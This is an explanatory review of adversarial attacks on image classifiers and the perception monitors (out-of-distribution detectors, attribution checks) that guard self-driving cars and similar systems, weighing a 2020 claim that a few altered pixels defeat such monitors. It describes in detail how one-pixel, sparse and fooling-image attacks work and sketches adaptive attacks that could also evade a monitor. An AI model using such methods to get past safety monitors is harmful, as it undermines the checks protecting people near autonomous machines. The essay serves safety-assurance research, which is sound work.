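# How small pixel changes defeat out-of-distribution detectors and attribution checks, and what this means for safety assurance

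## Two kinds of perception monitor and the claim that a few pixels defeat them

A perception monitor checks a neural network as it interprets sensor data, and can reject the network's output. Engineers consider such monitors for self-driving cars, drones, surgical robots and other machines that could injure someone if they misread an image. One design, the out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, measures how much the current image differs from the network's training images. Another, the attribution check, identifies the pixels responsible for the output and accepts the output only if those pixels are relevant. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, judged that changes to a few pixels can often defeat both designs, and that neither adds much to the argument that a system is safe.

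The object detector of a self-driving car is a typical network of this kind. For each camera image, it returns a list of objects, each with a position and a class such as vehicle, pedestrian or traffic signal. A tracker links each object to its earlier positions and predicts where it will go next, while a separate localizer estimates the car's own position. A fusion step combines everything into one map, which the planning software uses to steer and brake. The detector is usually a convolutional neural network, which applies small learned filters across the image in many successive layers. Developers train it on a vast number of images that people have labelled, adjusting its weights until its answers match the labels.

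A wrong label can cause errors well down this chain. Jha and colleagues describe how an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's radar and lidar (a laser scanner) labelled the victim a vehicle, then "other", then alternated between the two, then a bicycle, then unknown, then a bicycle again. Each time the label changed, the tracker stopped using the object's history, so it never established where the victim was heading. A camera's mistakes enter the map by the same route.

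Testing alone cannot rule such mistakes out. Studies cited by Jha and colleagues estimate that demonstrating acceptable safety would take between hundreds of millions and tens of billions of miles of driving. Conventional code can check whether the planning software has chosen a safe manoeuvre, provided the map is right, but checking the map is harder. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a laser can detect an obstacle in the road but cannot tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for every obstacle would be of little use. Nobody can write a rule that identifies pedestrians from raw pixel values, which is why developers used a neural network. The monitor therefore has to work from the network's inputs, internal values or outputs. When it rejects one of these, the car can switch to a backup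 sensor or hand control to a human.

### From class scores to a confidence score

For each candidate object, the last layer of the detector produces one number per class. These raw scores have no fixed scale. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_k)]

Here z_i is the score for class i and k is the number of classes. Suppose the scores are 5 for pedestrian, 2 for bicycle and 1 for mailbox. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5, so the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The largest probability is the confidence score. The simplest monitor rejects any output whose confidence score falls below a set value.

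Softmax depends only on the gaps between the scores. Scores of −5, −8 and −9 give the same 93.6%, even if the low numbers mean that the image matched none of the classes well. The probabilities must also add up to one across the classes the developers chose, whatever the image shows. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes whose labels do not include dogs. When a dog crosses the road, none of the available classes is correct, but softmax still divides the full 100% among them. They describe softmax as a normalization that was not designed to produce meaningful probabilities and often gives overconfident predictions.

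### Scoring how unfamiliar an image is

An OOD detector computes a different number, a score for how unfamiliar the input is. Its developers pick a quantity that tends to be low on training images. They compute it for familiar images held back from training and set a threshold that most of these, say 95%, stay under. In operation, the detector computes the same quantity for each new image and rejects those over the threshold.

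Such a number often comes from an autoencoder, a second neural network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of values and then rebuilds an approximation of the image from them. Because it is trained only on the training data, it should rebuild ordinary street scenes well and anything else badly. The score is the distance between the image and its reconstruction.

A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs it rejects, and its miss rate is the share of OOD inputs it accepts. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Suppose four familiar images score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four OOD images score 4, 5, 7 and 8. A threshold of 3.5 rejects every OOD image but also one of the four familiar images. Raising it to 6.5 removes that false alarm but misses half the OOD images.

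Researchers usually want a measure that does not depend on the choice of threshold, and the standard one is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. In the toy example, the OOD image scores higher in 14 of the 16 such pairs, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

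An AUROC describes a detector's average behaviour on images chosen at random from those the experimenters collected. Someone who can alter an image does not have to choose at random, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 may still fail on images that are almost identical to ones it handles correctly.

The word "unfamiliar" also covers several different cases. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) describe a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which the makers designed the car and claim that it is safe. A rare European sign lies inside that domain, but may appear in so few training images that the network never learns it. The network fails to learn some other signs because of how developers set up its training, even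 though the training set contains images of them. Hodge and colleagues treat all of these as out of distribution in a broad sense. A detector that compares images with the training set has a fair chance of flagging the Chinese sign, but little chance of flagging a sign that the training set contains and the network failed to learn.

For this reason, Ferreira and colleagues prefer to grade monitors on whether they catch incorrect predictions. The network's predictions can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones, so a high AUROC for separating the two kinds of input doesn't measure how many of the network's mistakes the monitor misses.

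### Attribution maps

An attribution map, or saliency map, gives each pixel a number for how much it contributed to the output. There are several ways to compute one. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, use a method called integrated gradients, which compares the image x with a baseline x′, for instance an entirely black picture. For pixel i the attribution is

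(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂M(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where M is the network's output for the class in question. The integral is less forbidding than it looks. The method fades the picture in from black, with α going from 0 to 1. At each stage it computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if pixel i alone became a little brighter. It averages these rates over the whole fade and multiplies the average by how far the pixel ended up from black. Added together, the attributions of all the pixels equal the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, so the map divides the class score among the pixels.

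The same authors use a photograph of a yawl, a small two-masted sailing boat, to show what a map can reveal. In the original, the pixels showing the people on board are among the 2% with the highest attribution. They drop out of the top 2% when the authors add an adversarial patch, a conspicuous printed pattern built to make the network misclassify whatever it appears on.

An attribution check turns the map into a decision to accept or reject. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2022), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, the slides of a talk with the same title as their earlier paper, give the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. If the pixels that drove the decision do not coincide with the animal's face, something is wrong. This check is awkward to build because it needs an independent way to find the face, and the obvious candidate is another neural network. The 2019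 attribution paper avoids this problem by blacking out the pixels with the highest attribution and testing whether the label stays the same. In both designs, the map shows which part of the image the network relied on but not whether it interpreted that part correctly, so a network can rely on the pixels that show a pedestrian and still classify the pedestrian as a mailbox.

### Measuring the size of a change

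"A few pixels" is one way for a change to be small, and much of the research on manipulated images concerns another. Three measures are in common use. Take the altered image, subtract the original, and look at the list of differences:

- L0 counts the differences that are not zero.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, the ordinary straight-line distance.
- L-infinity is the largest single difference, ignoring its sign.

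Many experiments use colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image has 3,072 values, which are convenient to put on a scale from 0 to 1. One possible change to such an image shifts every value by 8/255, about 3% of the range, which is hard to see. Another turns a single pixel from black to white and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Change | L0 (values changed) | L2 | L-infinity |
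|---|---|---|---|
| Every value shifted by 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One pixel shifted by the full range in all three channels | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

The L2 figures are √3,072 × 8/255 for the faint change and √3 for the single pixel. By that measure the two are practically the same size. By L0 the faint change is about a thousand times larger, and by L-infinity it is about 32 times smaller. (Some researchers count pixels for L0 and some count values, so that one altered pixel may appear as 1 or as 3.)

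A result under one measure of change therefore does not necessarily hold under another. A monitor that resists every change of up to 8/255 per value may still fail when a single pixel is turned white, and one that fails under faint changes to the whole image may still withstand changes to five pixels. Here, a "few-pixel change" is one that is small in L0, with each pixel free to change by any amount. A "small whole-image change" alters many or all pixels slightly and is small in L2 or L-infinity. Patches and stickers fit neither description, because they can change many pixels by any amount. One patch in the 2019 attribution experiments measured 50 by 50 pixels, or 2,500 pixels in total.

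### The 2020 claim

The paper's sentence about monitors follows from a general view of neural networks. Jha and colleagues agree with the computer scientist Judea Pearl that these networks do extremely sophisticated curve fitting. Developers fit the curve to the training images and hope that live images will behave like the training images near them. But Jha and colleagues observe that failures in safety-critical systems often come from unanticipated cases that differ abruptly from the cases around them. This shapes how they interpret adversarial examples, which are images with minor alterations, typically invisible to a person, that change a classifier's answer. Most researchers treat these as attacks to defend against, but Jha and colleagues think they matter more as a sign that around every correctly classified image there may be several misclassified ones "just a few pixel changes away".

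They then ask whether an architecture around the network could detect its failures, and describe two ways of estimating confidence in the current output. The first estimates whether the input resembles the training data, with the autoencoder as the main example. The second finds the parts of the input that contributed most directly to the output and checks that they relate to the feature concerned. The authors consider it "prudent" to use such methods, but say they "can often be defeated by changes to a few pixels" and do not add much to assurance.

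An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Many industries require an approved case before a system goes into service. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider how the classical principles behind such arguments apply to systems that use machine learning. Assurance credit is the reduction in estimated failure probability that the case may claim for one component. Someone can therefore think that a monitor catches some errors and is worth including, yet hold that the safety case can claim little credit for it.

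The claim about pixels is empirical, and the paper does not test it. The paper is, in its own words, "purely conceptual", with no mathematics or case study, and it gives no reference for the claim. It does draw a parallel with defences against adversarial examples, and on the previous page it mentions that the security researchers Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting such images. It also cites an analysis by Adi Shamir and colleagues of why changing a few input values is enough to mislead a network, but that analysis covers a classifier with no monitor attached. None of this shows that a few pixels defeat an OOD detector or an attribution check, so any evidence for the claim would have to come from other work.

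The reference for the attribution approach does not support the claim either. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Data Manifolds*, by Jha, Jang and colleagues, was presented at the 2018 military communications conference MILCOM, and its method does not use attribution. The method assumes that the training images lie on or near a manifold, a surface of far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images, and flags a new image that lies too far from this surface, which is a form of OOD detection. The results also favour the monitor, because adversarial images lay farther from the surface than normal ones, and the distance grew with the confidence of the attack. The experiments focus on an attack that may alter every pixel by a small bounded amount, so they do not test few-pixel changes.

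This looks like a mistake in the bibliography. The first author had published work on attribution by then, including the 2019 masking study, which lists the MILCOM paper among "manifold-based" defences. *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) also proposed using attributions to gauge whether a network's output should be trusted. Either paper would have suited the sentence better. The description of attribution checks is still accurate, but anyone who follows the reference to find a defeated attribution check will find an OOD detector that worked.

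The judgement about assurance depends less on pixel changes than the 2020 wording suggests. In the 2022 slides, Jha and colleagues list the same two checks but don't mention few-pixel changes. They write that the checks "yield some improvement", but not to the levels required, by which they mean a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ or lower. A monitor could withstand every known manipulation and still fall far short of that. They favour a different architecture, in which a model of the world predicts what the sensor readings should be. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) similarly argue, in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, that engineers should aim for the "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI".

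Some safety engineers view these monitors more favourably. Hodge and colleagues call OOD detection a crucial component for highly autonomous systems, and set out how it can support a safety case throughout a system's life. The two sides disagree partly because they consider different hazards. Hodge and colleagues are mainly concerned with fog, nightfall, blurred lenses and gaps in the training data, and a detector can be useful against all of these even if someone with access to the pixels could get past it. It is hard to say how useful, because Ferreira and colleagues found conflicting experimental results across the literature and no basis yet for firm conclusions about which mechanisms work. They also expect deliberately altered inputs to get past general-purpose monitors.

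The word "defeated" in the 2020 sentence could mean two things. A few altered pixels might make a monitor reject an image that the network had read correctly, which on a road means needless braking, a nuisance and sometimes a danger. Or they might make the monitor accept an image that the network has misread, which is the failure the monitor was there to prevent. The second result is harder for an attacker to achieve, because the same altered image has to produce a wrong answer from the network and a passing score from the monitor. Researchers call an attack that aims at both, with knowledge of how the monitor works, an adaptive attack. An experiment in which a few pixels change the network's answer, with no monitor in place, shows that the network can be fooled but not that the same image would pass a monitor.

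## Changing a classifier's answer with one or a few pixels

A monitor is useful only when the network's answer is wrong, so how much it has to catch depends on how easily a few altered pixels can cause a wrong answer. Since 2017, researchers have measured this mostly on classifiers (networks that give one label to a whole picture) without monitors, using a few standard image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 by 28 grey pixels (784 in total). CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels (1,024 in total) in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, which most networks take in at 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total). At that size, one pixel is about fifty times as large a share of a CIFAR-10 image as of an ImageNet image.

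### One pixel, found by trial and error

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, tried changing a single pixel. Their attacker can submit images to the network and see the class probabilities, but knows nothing about its weights. The attacker chooses five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. Trying every combination on a CIFAR-10 image would take about 17 billion submissions, so Su and colleagues used differential evolution, a search method that keeps a population of guesses and improves it by recombining them.

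The search starts with 400 random candidates. In each round it makes 400 new ones, each by taking one existing candidate and adding half the difference between two others. (The paper's formula adds the two instead of subtracting them, evidently a misprint.) For example, if three candidates have horizontal positions 10, 20 and 14, the new position is 10 + 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 13. The network classifies the image with the new pixel, and the new candidate replaces its predecessor if the network gives a higher probability to the wrong class that the attacker wants. Each new candidate is compared with only one predecessor, which keeps the population varied and makes the search less likely to settle on a mediocre pixel. The search runs for at most 100 rounds.

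The best-known success rates for one-pixel attacks are 68.7%, 72.9% and 63.5% on three convolutional networks. They were measured on a version of CIFAR-10 distributed by the competition site Kaggle, in which some images are rotated, blurred or speckled with bad pixels. The sample also included images that the network had misclassified before the attack. On the original CIFAR-10 images, counting only those that the network first classified correctly, the rates were 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4%. These lower rates are the relevant ones for a monitor because they measure how often changing one pixel turns a right answer into a wrong one. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), a later analysis with the same search settings, also excluded images that the network had already misclassified.

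Su and colleagues attacked 150 ImageNet photographs and succeeded with 16% of them. The network was AlexNet, an early design that labelled only 57% of the photographs correctly before the attack.

Some label changes were much easier to produce than others. For example, the attack often changed "cat" to "dog" but hardly ever to "car". Repainting random pixels in random colours changed the label of about half the Kaggle images on one network, but only 16% on another. With three pixels instead of one, the evolutionary search changed the label of 86.5% of the Kaggle images.

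Later accounts have exaggerated these figures. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, write that altering a single pixel "can reliably induce high-confidence misclassification". But on the original CIFAR-10 images, the attack failed between 65% and 77% of the time, and when it worked, the average confidence in the wrong label was between 54% and 60%. The review is more useful as a survey of the field. Among its 32 selected studies, differential evolution is still the dominant method and small benchmarks are overused. The review leaves the vulnerability of transformers, a newer type of network, as a question for future research. The best current measurements come from studies that allow changes to more than one pixel.

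### Following a nearly flat boundary

Trial and error gets slow as images get larger, but an attacker who has the network itself can compute gradients instead. The images that a network labels "cat" fill one region of the space of all possible images, and a decision boundary separates them from images with other labels. Finding the smallest set of pixels that can be changed to move an image across this boundary is an NP-hard problem, and nobody has an efficient general method for solving it. But the boundary is nearly flat close to ordinary images, so *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) uses gradients to approximate it with a flat one, which takes only simple arithmetic to cross.

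SparseFool first runs an older attack, DeepFool, which changes the whole image slightly and brings it close to the nearest point on the classifier's decision boundary. The gradients there give each colour value a weight that measures how far changing it moves the image towards the other side. SparseFool then changes the value with the largest weight. If that value reaches its permitted limit before the image crosses the boundary, SparseFool changes the value with the next largest weight.

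Suppose the weighted changes must add up to 2.5, and the three values with the largest weights, 4, 2 and 1, can each change by at most 0.5. Changing the first by 0.5 contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. Changing the second by 0.25 supplies the remaining 0.5, so the third stays the same. The image may still have its old label, because the real boundary is only locally flat. If so, SparseFool estimates the boundary again from the new position and repeats the procedure.

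Restricting pixel values to the permitted range makes a great difference. A simpler method that ignored the range fooled VGG-16, a common convolutional network, on almost every ImageNet photograph by changing 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19. Replacing the impossible colours with valid ones cut the success rate to 13%. SparseFool keeps values within the range from the start. It fooled four ImageNet networks on all of the 4,000 photographs tested, typically by changing between 0.14% and 0.29% of the pixels (about 90 for VGG-16). Setting the same number of random values to their extremes fooled the networks only 10% to 18% of the time, so the choice of pixels matters a lot when so few are changed.

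The altered pixels need not be glaring, because in the paper's experiments, allowing each value to change by more than about 25 steps out of 255 hardly reduced the number of pixels required. The changes were also mostly specific to one network. Pixels computed for one ImageNet network fooled another between 8% and 28% of the time, so an attacker who can neither inspect nor query the target network is much worse off.

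### Trying the extreme colours

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, changed fewer pixels and used no gradients. Their attack, CornerSearch, tries each pixel in the eight most extreme colours, those with red, green and blue each either absent or at full strength. This makes 8,192 trial images for a CIFAR-10 image and about 400,000 for an ImageNet photograph. If one of them changes the label, the attack stops. Otherwise, CornerSearch ranks the single-pixel changes by how much each narrowed the gap between the scores of the correct class and a rival. It then combines random picks from the top 100, favouring higher-ranked ones, first two at a time, then three, and so on.

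Croce and Hein ran both attacks on the same networks. The table gives the median number of pixels that each attack changed.

| Images | Pixels in the image | SparseFool | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 12 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 12 | 2 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 50,176 | 101 | 50 |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones. The test used only 89 of its photographs, and CornerSearch failed on about 7% of them even when allowed to change 1,000 pixels. In these experiments, "a few pixels" means about two on a thumbnail and several dozen on a modest-sized photograph, although the larger number is a smaller share of the image (0.1% against 0.2%). None of the experiments used images as large as those from a car's camera.

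Fifty pixels in extreme colours are easy to see, so Croce and Hein built a version of the attack that alters pixels only where the picture already varies and changes their brightness rather than their hue. In one example it changed 2.7% of the pixels, and the result is very hard to tell from the original. It succeeded on 50% to 70% of images on ordinary networks, less often than the unrestricted attack.

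They also tested a defence, adversarial training, in which developers attack the training images and train the network to label the altered versions correctly. This required a faster attack, so they wrote PGD0, which repeatedly changes the whole image in the direction that most increases the network's error, then keeps only a fixed number of the most important pixel changes and undoes the rest. When CornerSearch could change ten pixels per image on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network labelled 2% of images correctly. A network trained against small whole-image changes labelled 11% correctly, and one trained against few-pixel changes labelled 46% correctly. Training against few-pixel changes reduced accuracy on unaltered images by about six percentage points.

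### Why a few coordinates should be enough

Jha, Rushby and Shankar cited a theoretical explanation of such results when they made their 2020 claim. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue that in a network with m classes, changing about m input values should be enough to make the network assign any input to any class the attacker chooses, regardless of how deep the network is or how many pixels the image has.

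The argument concerns networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between the two states, each class score responds to each pixel at a fixed rate. Take a grey picture and a network with two classes that currently scores it 5 for cat and 1 for dog. Suppose that raising pixel A by one unit adds 2 to the cat score and 1 to the dog score, and that raising pixel B by one unit adds 1 to cat and 3 to dog. The attacker wants 2 for cat and 4 for dog, and so has to find changes a and b for which

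2a + b = −3 and a + 3b = 3.

The solution is a = −2.4 and b = 1.8. The two scores give two equations, and two adjustable pixels can satisfy them whatever the other pixels are. Matching the scores for ten classes would take ten adjustable values.

In a real network the rates change whenever a unit switches. To handle this, Shamir and colleagues choose any image of the target class and draw a straight line to it from the original image. The attacker then reproduces the sequence of scores along this line by adjusting only the chosen pixels, solving the equations again after every switch. This may take thousands of steps, but they all change the same few pixels, so the L0 distance from the original does not grow. Under L2 the steps could add up to a large distance, and the argument would fail. At some switches, the changes given by the equations on each side lead back towards the other side.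 One extra pixel helps the attacker get past these points, so the predicted number of pixels is m + 1.

A simpler case in the same paper shows why changing only a few coordinates can be enough. Twenty flat boundaries can cut a space into 2²⁰ cells, or about a million, each defined by which side of every boundary it lies on. An attacker who changes two coordinates in various proportions can move towards 40 different cells. With 250 coordinates there are 31,125 pairs, and 31,125 × 40 is about 1.2 million, slightly more than the number of cells. Many pairs lead to the same cells, and in the paper's simulation the pairs reached about 35% of all cells, but this share rose quickly towards 100% as coordinates were added.

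How far this argument applies to photographs depends mainly on its assumption that every input can take any value from minus to plus infinity. In the worked example, pixel A has to fall by 2.4 and pixel B rise by 1.8, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. When SparseFool's predecessor was restricted to valid colours, its success rate dropped to 13%. The argument also requires that its equations have a solution, which they almost always do, and that its path does not stall partway. The paper leaves this last condition unproved and presents the general claim as a conjecture. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect misclassified inputs a few coordinates away, but it does not prove that every network with many classes must have them among valid images.

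In their own small test, Shamir and colleagues trained a simple network on MNIST and picked the 11 pixels that varied most across the training images. By changing these, they made the network classify a 7 as each of the other nine digits, although many runs failed. They never succeeded with ten pixels. Attacks on photographs often need fewer changes than the theory suggests because any wrong label counts as success, whereas Shamir and colleagues steer every score to a value chosen in advance.

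Two years later, Shamir's group published a separate account of altered images, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021). It considers only two classes and only L2 distance, and does not cite the earlier paper. In this model, training first moves the decision boundary close to the manifold of natural images, then forms shallow dimples in the boundary that put each training image on the correct side. A tiny step off the manifold is then enough to cross the boundary. The model offers an answer to the question about L2 distances that the 2019 paper had listed as open, but it does not cover how many pixels an attacker needs to change.

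### Attacks and defences in 2026

Newer attacks have made most of the older success rates obsolete. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) presents the strongest single attack so far for a fixed number of pixels, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). GRS starts from the problem that a gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, while a sparse attack may turn a pixel from black to white, a change so large that the prediction is often wrong. On some networks, changing the pixels that looked most promising made the correct label harder to overturn.

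GRS therefore uses the gradient only to propose changes. It starts with a random set of pixels and swaps some of them for others at each step. The gradient influences which pixels are removed and added, and sets each new pixel to one of the eight extreme colours. The network then classifies the result, and GRS keeps the swap only if it brought the image closer to a wrong label. If GRS accepts every swap instead, between 9 and 29 more images in every hundred survive the attack. The previous standard was an ensemble of three attacks, which counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble on 8 of the 18 main test settings, weaker on one and about equal on the rest, using less than half the computation.

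It is also fast, processing 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in under three minutes on one graphics processor. In 2018, Modas and colleagues measured 103 to 167 seconds per image for the one-pixel method, on older hardware.

The table shows the percentage of all test images that each network still labels correctly after the attack. Images that the network misclassified before the attack count as failures.

| Network and training | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
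|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 6.0 | 0.1 | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, against L-infinity changes | 45.2 | 22.5 | 4.6 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, against L2 changes | 59.6 | 32.1 | 6.4 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, sparse training (sAT) | 71.2 | 57.3 | 34.8 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, sparse training (sTRADES) | – | – | 58.0 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, transformer, against L-infinity changes | – | – | 8.5 | – | – |
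| ImageNet, ordinary | – | – | 17.2 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| ImageNet, against L-infinity changes | – | – | 20.3 | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet, transformer, against L-infinity changes | – | – | 44.6 | 26.4 | 14.5 |

(For the specially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the figures at five and ten pixels come from an earlier variant of GRS that performs equally well on this dataset.)

Changing ten pixels on CIFAR-10, or 100 on ImageNet, is enough to fool an ordinary network on almost every image. Older attacks make these networks look much more robust than they are. With 50 pixels on the ordinary ImageNet network, Croce and Hein's PGD0 leaves 48% of images correctly labelled, while GRS leaves 3%.

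Training against small changes to the whole image helps more than Modas and colleagues thought. They found that it raised the number of pixels SparseFool needed on CIFAR-10 from about 13 to 25, which they judged a slight improvement. In the 2026 figures, it raises the share of images that withstand five-pixel changes from 6% to 45%. The benefit is almost gone at 20 pixels, and on ImageNet there is little benefit at any of the three pixel budgets.

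Training against sparse attacks works better. The sAT and sTRADES networks in the table were trained with methods that Zhong, Huang and Liu published in 2024, which use images altered by a gradient-based sparse attack. sTRADES balances accuracy on clean images against stability on altered ones. The two networks appear to classify 75% and 80% of test images correctly when tested with that same attack at 20 pixels. A random search that ignores gradients lowers these figures to 35% and 61%, and GRS lowers the second to 58%. The training had partly taught the networks to have misleading gradients, so testing only with the attack used in training would have overestimated the first network's resistance by a factor of two.

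Even so, 58% is a real gain, and it counts against the 2019 prediction by Shamir and colleagues that adversarial training would not affect whether such inputs exist. With ten classes, their argument requires changing 11 values, which fit in four colour pixels. Here, most test images withstood the best single attack even when it changed 20 pixels, all kept to valid colours. A stronger attack may break more of them, since only a mathematical proof could show that no harmful change exists. But for images that a camera could produce, how developers train the network greatly affects what attackers can find.

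The transformer in the table is XCiT, which relates its feature channels (the patterns it detects) to one another across the whole image. With 50 pixels changed on ImageNet, it kept its answer on 26% of images, against 4% to 8% for three convolutional networks that, like XCiT, were trained to resist whole-image changes. These results are not enough to credit the architecture, because XCiT's 8.5% on CIFAR-10 is within the 3% to 12% range of eight convolutional networks with comparable training, and the study includes no transformer with ordinary training.

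Other recent work extends the attacks to new targets and shapes. *XSPA* (2026) changes only pixels along two crossing diagonal lines and reports that this substantially disrupts six vision-language models, which answer questions about images or describe them. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) presents an algorithm that can minimize the number of colour values, pixels or groups of pixels it changes. Changes confined to a few groups resemble dirt on a lens more than scattered dots do.

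### The missing monitor

All of these attacks are designed only to change the label, so even the simplest monitor, a minimum confidence score, might still reject a successful image. On AlexNet, the average confidence in the wrong label after a one-pixel attack was 23%, so a threshold of 50% would have rejected many of the altered photographs, along with an unknown number of unaltered ones. The newer attacks stop as soon as the label changes, when the image has only just crossed the decision boundary and the network is likely to give two classes similar scores.

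An adaptive attack could target the detector as well as the classifier. The evolutionary search of Su and colleagues needs only numbers to compare, so it could look for pixels that change the label and also keep an OOD detector's score below its threshold, provided the attacker can observe that score. GRS could do the same with a different measure of success. Meeting this second requirement might take two more pixels or two hundred, or no few-pixel change might satisfy both. The experiments used classifiers without detectors, so they don't show which is true, or whether the altered pixels would stand out in an attribution map.

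## Nearly blank images that networks label with near certainty

The attacks on photographs stop at the first wrong label, but other researchers have aimed for high confidence. They start from noise or a blank canvas and adjust it until a network labels it as a chosen object with near certainty. SPOOF, published in December 2025, comes closest to beating a confidence monitor by changing few pixels in an ImageNet-size image. It starts from a black image and changes a few percent of its pixels.

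### Fooling images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) calls such pictures "fooling images". The search used to find them stores the best image so far for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each round, it randomly alters a copy of a stored image and runs the copy through AlexNet. If the copy scores higher for any class than the image stored for that class, the copy replaces it.

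One version of the search alters pixel values independently and produces images like television static. After 20,000 generations, median confidence was only 21.6%, although it reached 99% for 45 classes. The other version evolves a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produces stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. Median confidence for these images was 88.1% after 5,000 generations. People would not recognize most of them, but many contain a hint of the object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball.

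The static images got low confidence mainly because the search was short. When SPOOF's developers reran the search on AlexNet with about 50,000 queries per class instead of 8,000, the median confidence rose from 26% to 99.9%.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the region on one side of a decision boundary can be far larger than the part that the training photographs occupy. An image deep inside the "baseball" region gets a high score for baseball even if it is nothing like a photograph of a baseball. Using three networks together did not solve the problem, because a search for images that raised their average confidence still reached 90% for 231 classes.

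### Five pixels on a plain background

In *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020) made fooling images without even hints of the target object. These sparse fooling images are a single colour except for a few pixels, chosen with the same evolutionary search as the one-pixel attack. For a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, changing five pixels of a black image was enough to produce an average confidence of 99% in each of the ten classes. The network gave the unchanged black image 62% confidence for "cat", 35% for "frog" and almost none for the other classes.

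Other combinations were much harder. On ResNet-50, five pixels on a black background produced 99% for "plane" but 0% for "car" and "dog". On a blue background, the search failed to make VGG-16 label the image a car, even with 125 pixels.

Kumano and colleagues also proved when such images must exist for some simple classifiers. For example, a two-class classifier might score each class by a weighted sum of the pixel values, where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. A black image gives both classes a score of zero, so each gets 50%. Fully brightening a pixel adds a fixed amount to the first class's lead, and 99% confidence requires a lead of ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. If the five most useful pixels add 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, brightening those five is enough. The proofs keep every pixel within its valid range, but they do not extend to deep networks.

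The method mostly failed on ImageNet. Nearly all the five-pixel attempts on ResNet-50 ended with low confidence. A much longer search found one grey image with ten altered pixels that the network labelled a centipede with 91% confidence. That search used 1,000 candidates and 30,000 rounds, or about 30 million submissions to the network.

### SPOOF

SPOOF has a simpler search and needs far fewer submissions. It starts with a black image and a target class, such as "chainlink fence". At each step, it sets one of a random pixel's three colour channels to a random value. It keeps the new value if the network's probability for "chainlink fence" goes up, and otherwise restores the old one. The attacker needs to see the class probabilities but nothing inside the network.

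The developers ran SPOOF for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on the transformer ViT-B/16 and two convolutional networks, with 50,000 submissions per class and five random seeds.

| Network | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Median share of pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.9% | 75.4% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 79.5% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 3.62% |

The means for the convolutional networks are well below the medians, so a minority of classes resisted the attack. Almost none did on the transformer, where the median reached 95% after only 13,700 submissions.

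The published definition does not make clear whether these shares are of the image's 50,176 pixels or its 150,528 colour values. Each step changes one colour value. If the shares are of pixels, SPOOF changed about 630 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,820 for ViT-B/16. If they are of colour values, it changed about 1,880 and 5,450 values, possibly in nearly as many different pixels. Either way, SPOOF changed a small part of the image, but more than "a few pixels" in the sense of the 2020 claim. The attacks on ImageNet photographs needed 50 to 100 pixels.

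But SPOOF keeps any change that helps, even slightly, so its pixel counts are not minimums. The ten-pixel centipede suggests that some classes need far fewer pixels.

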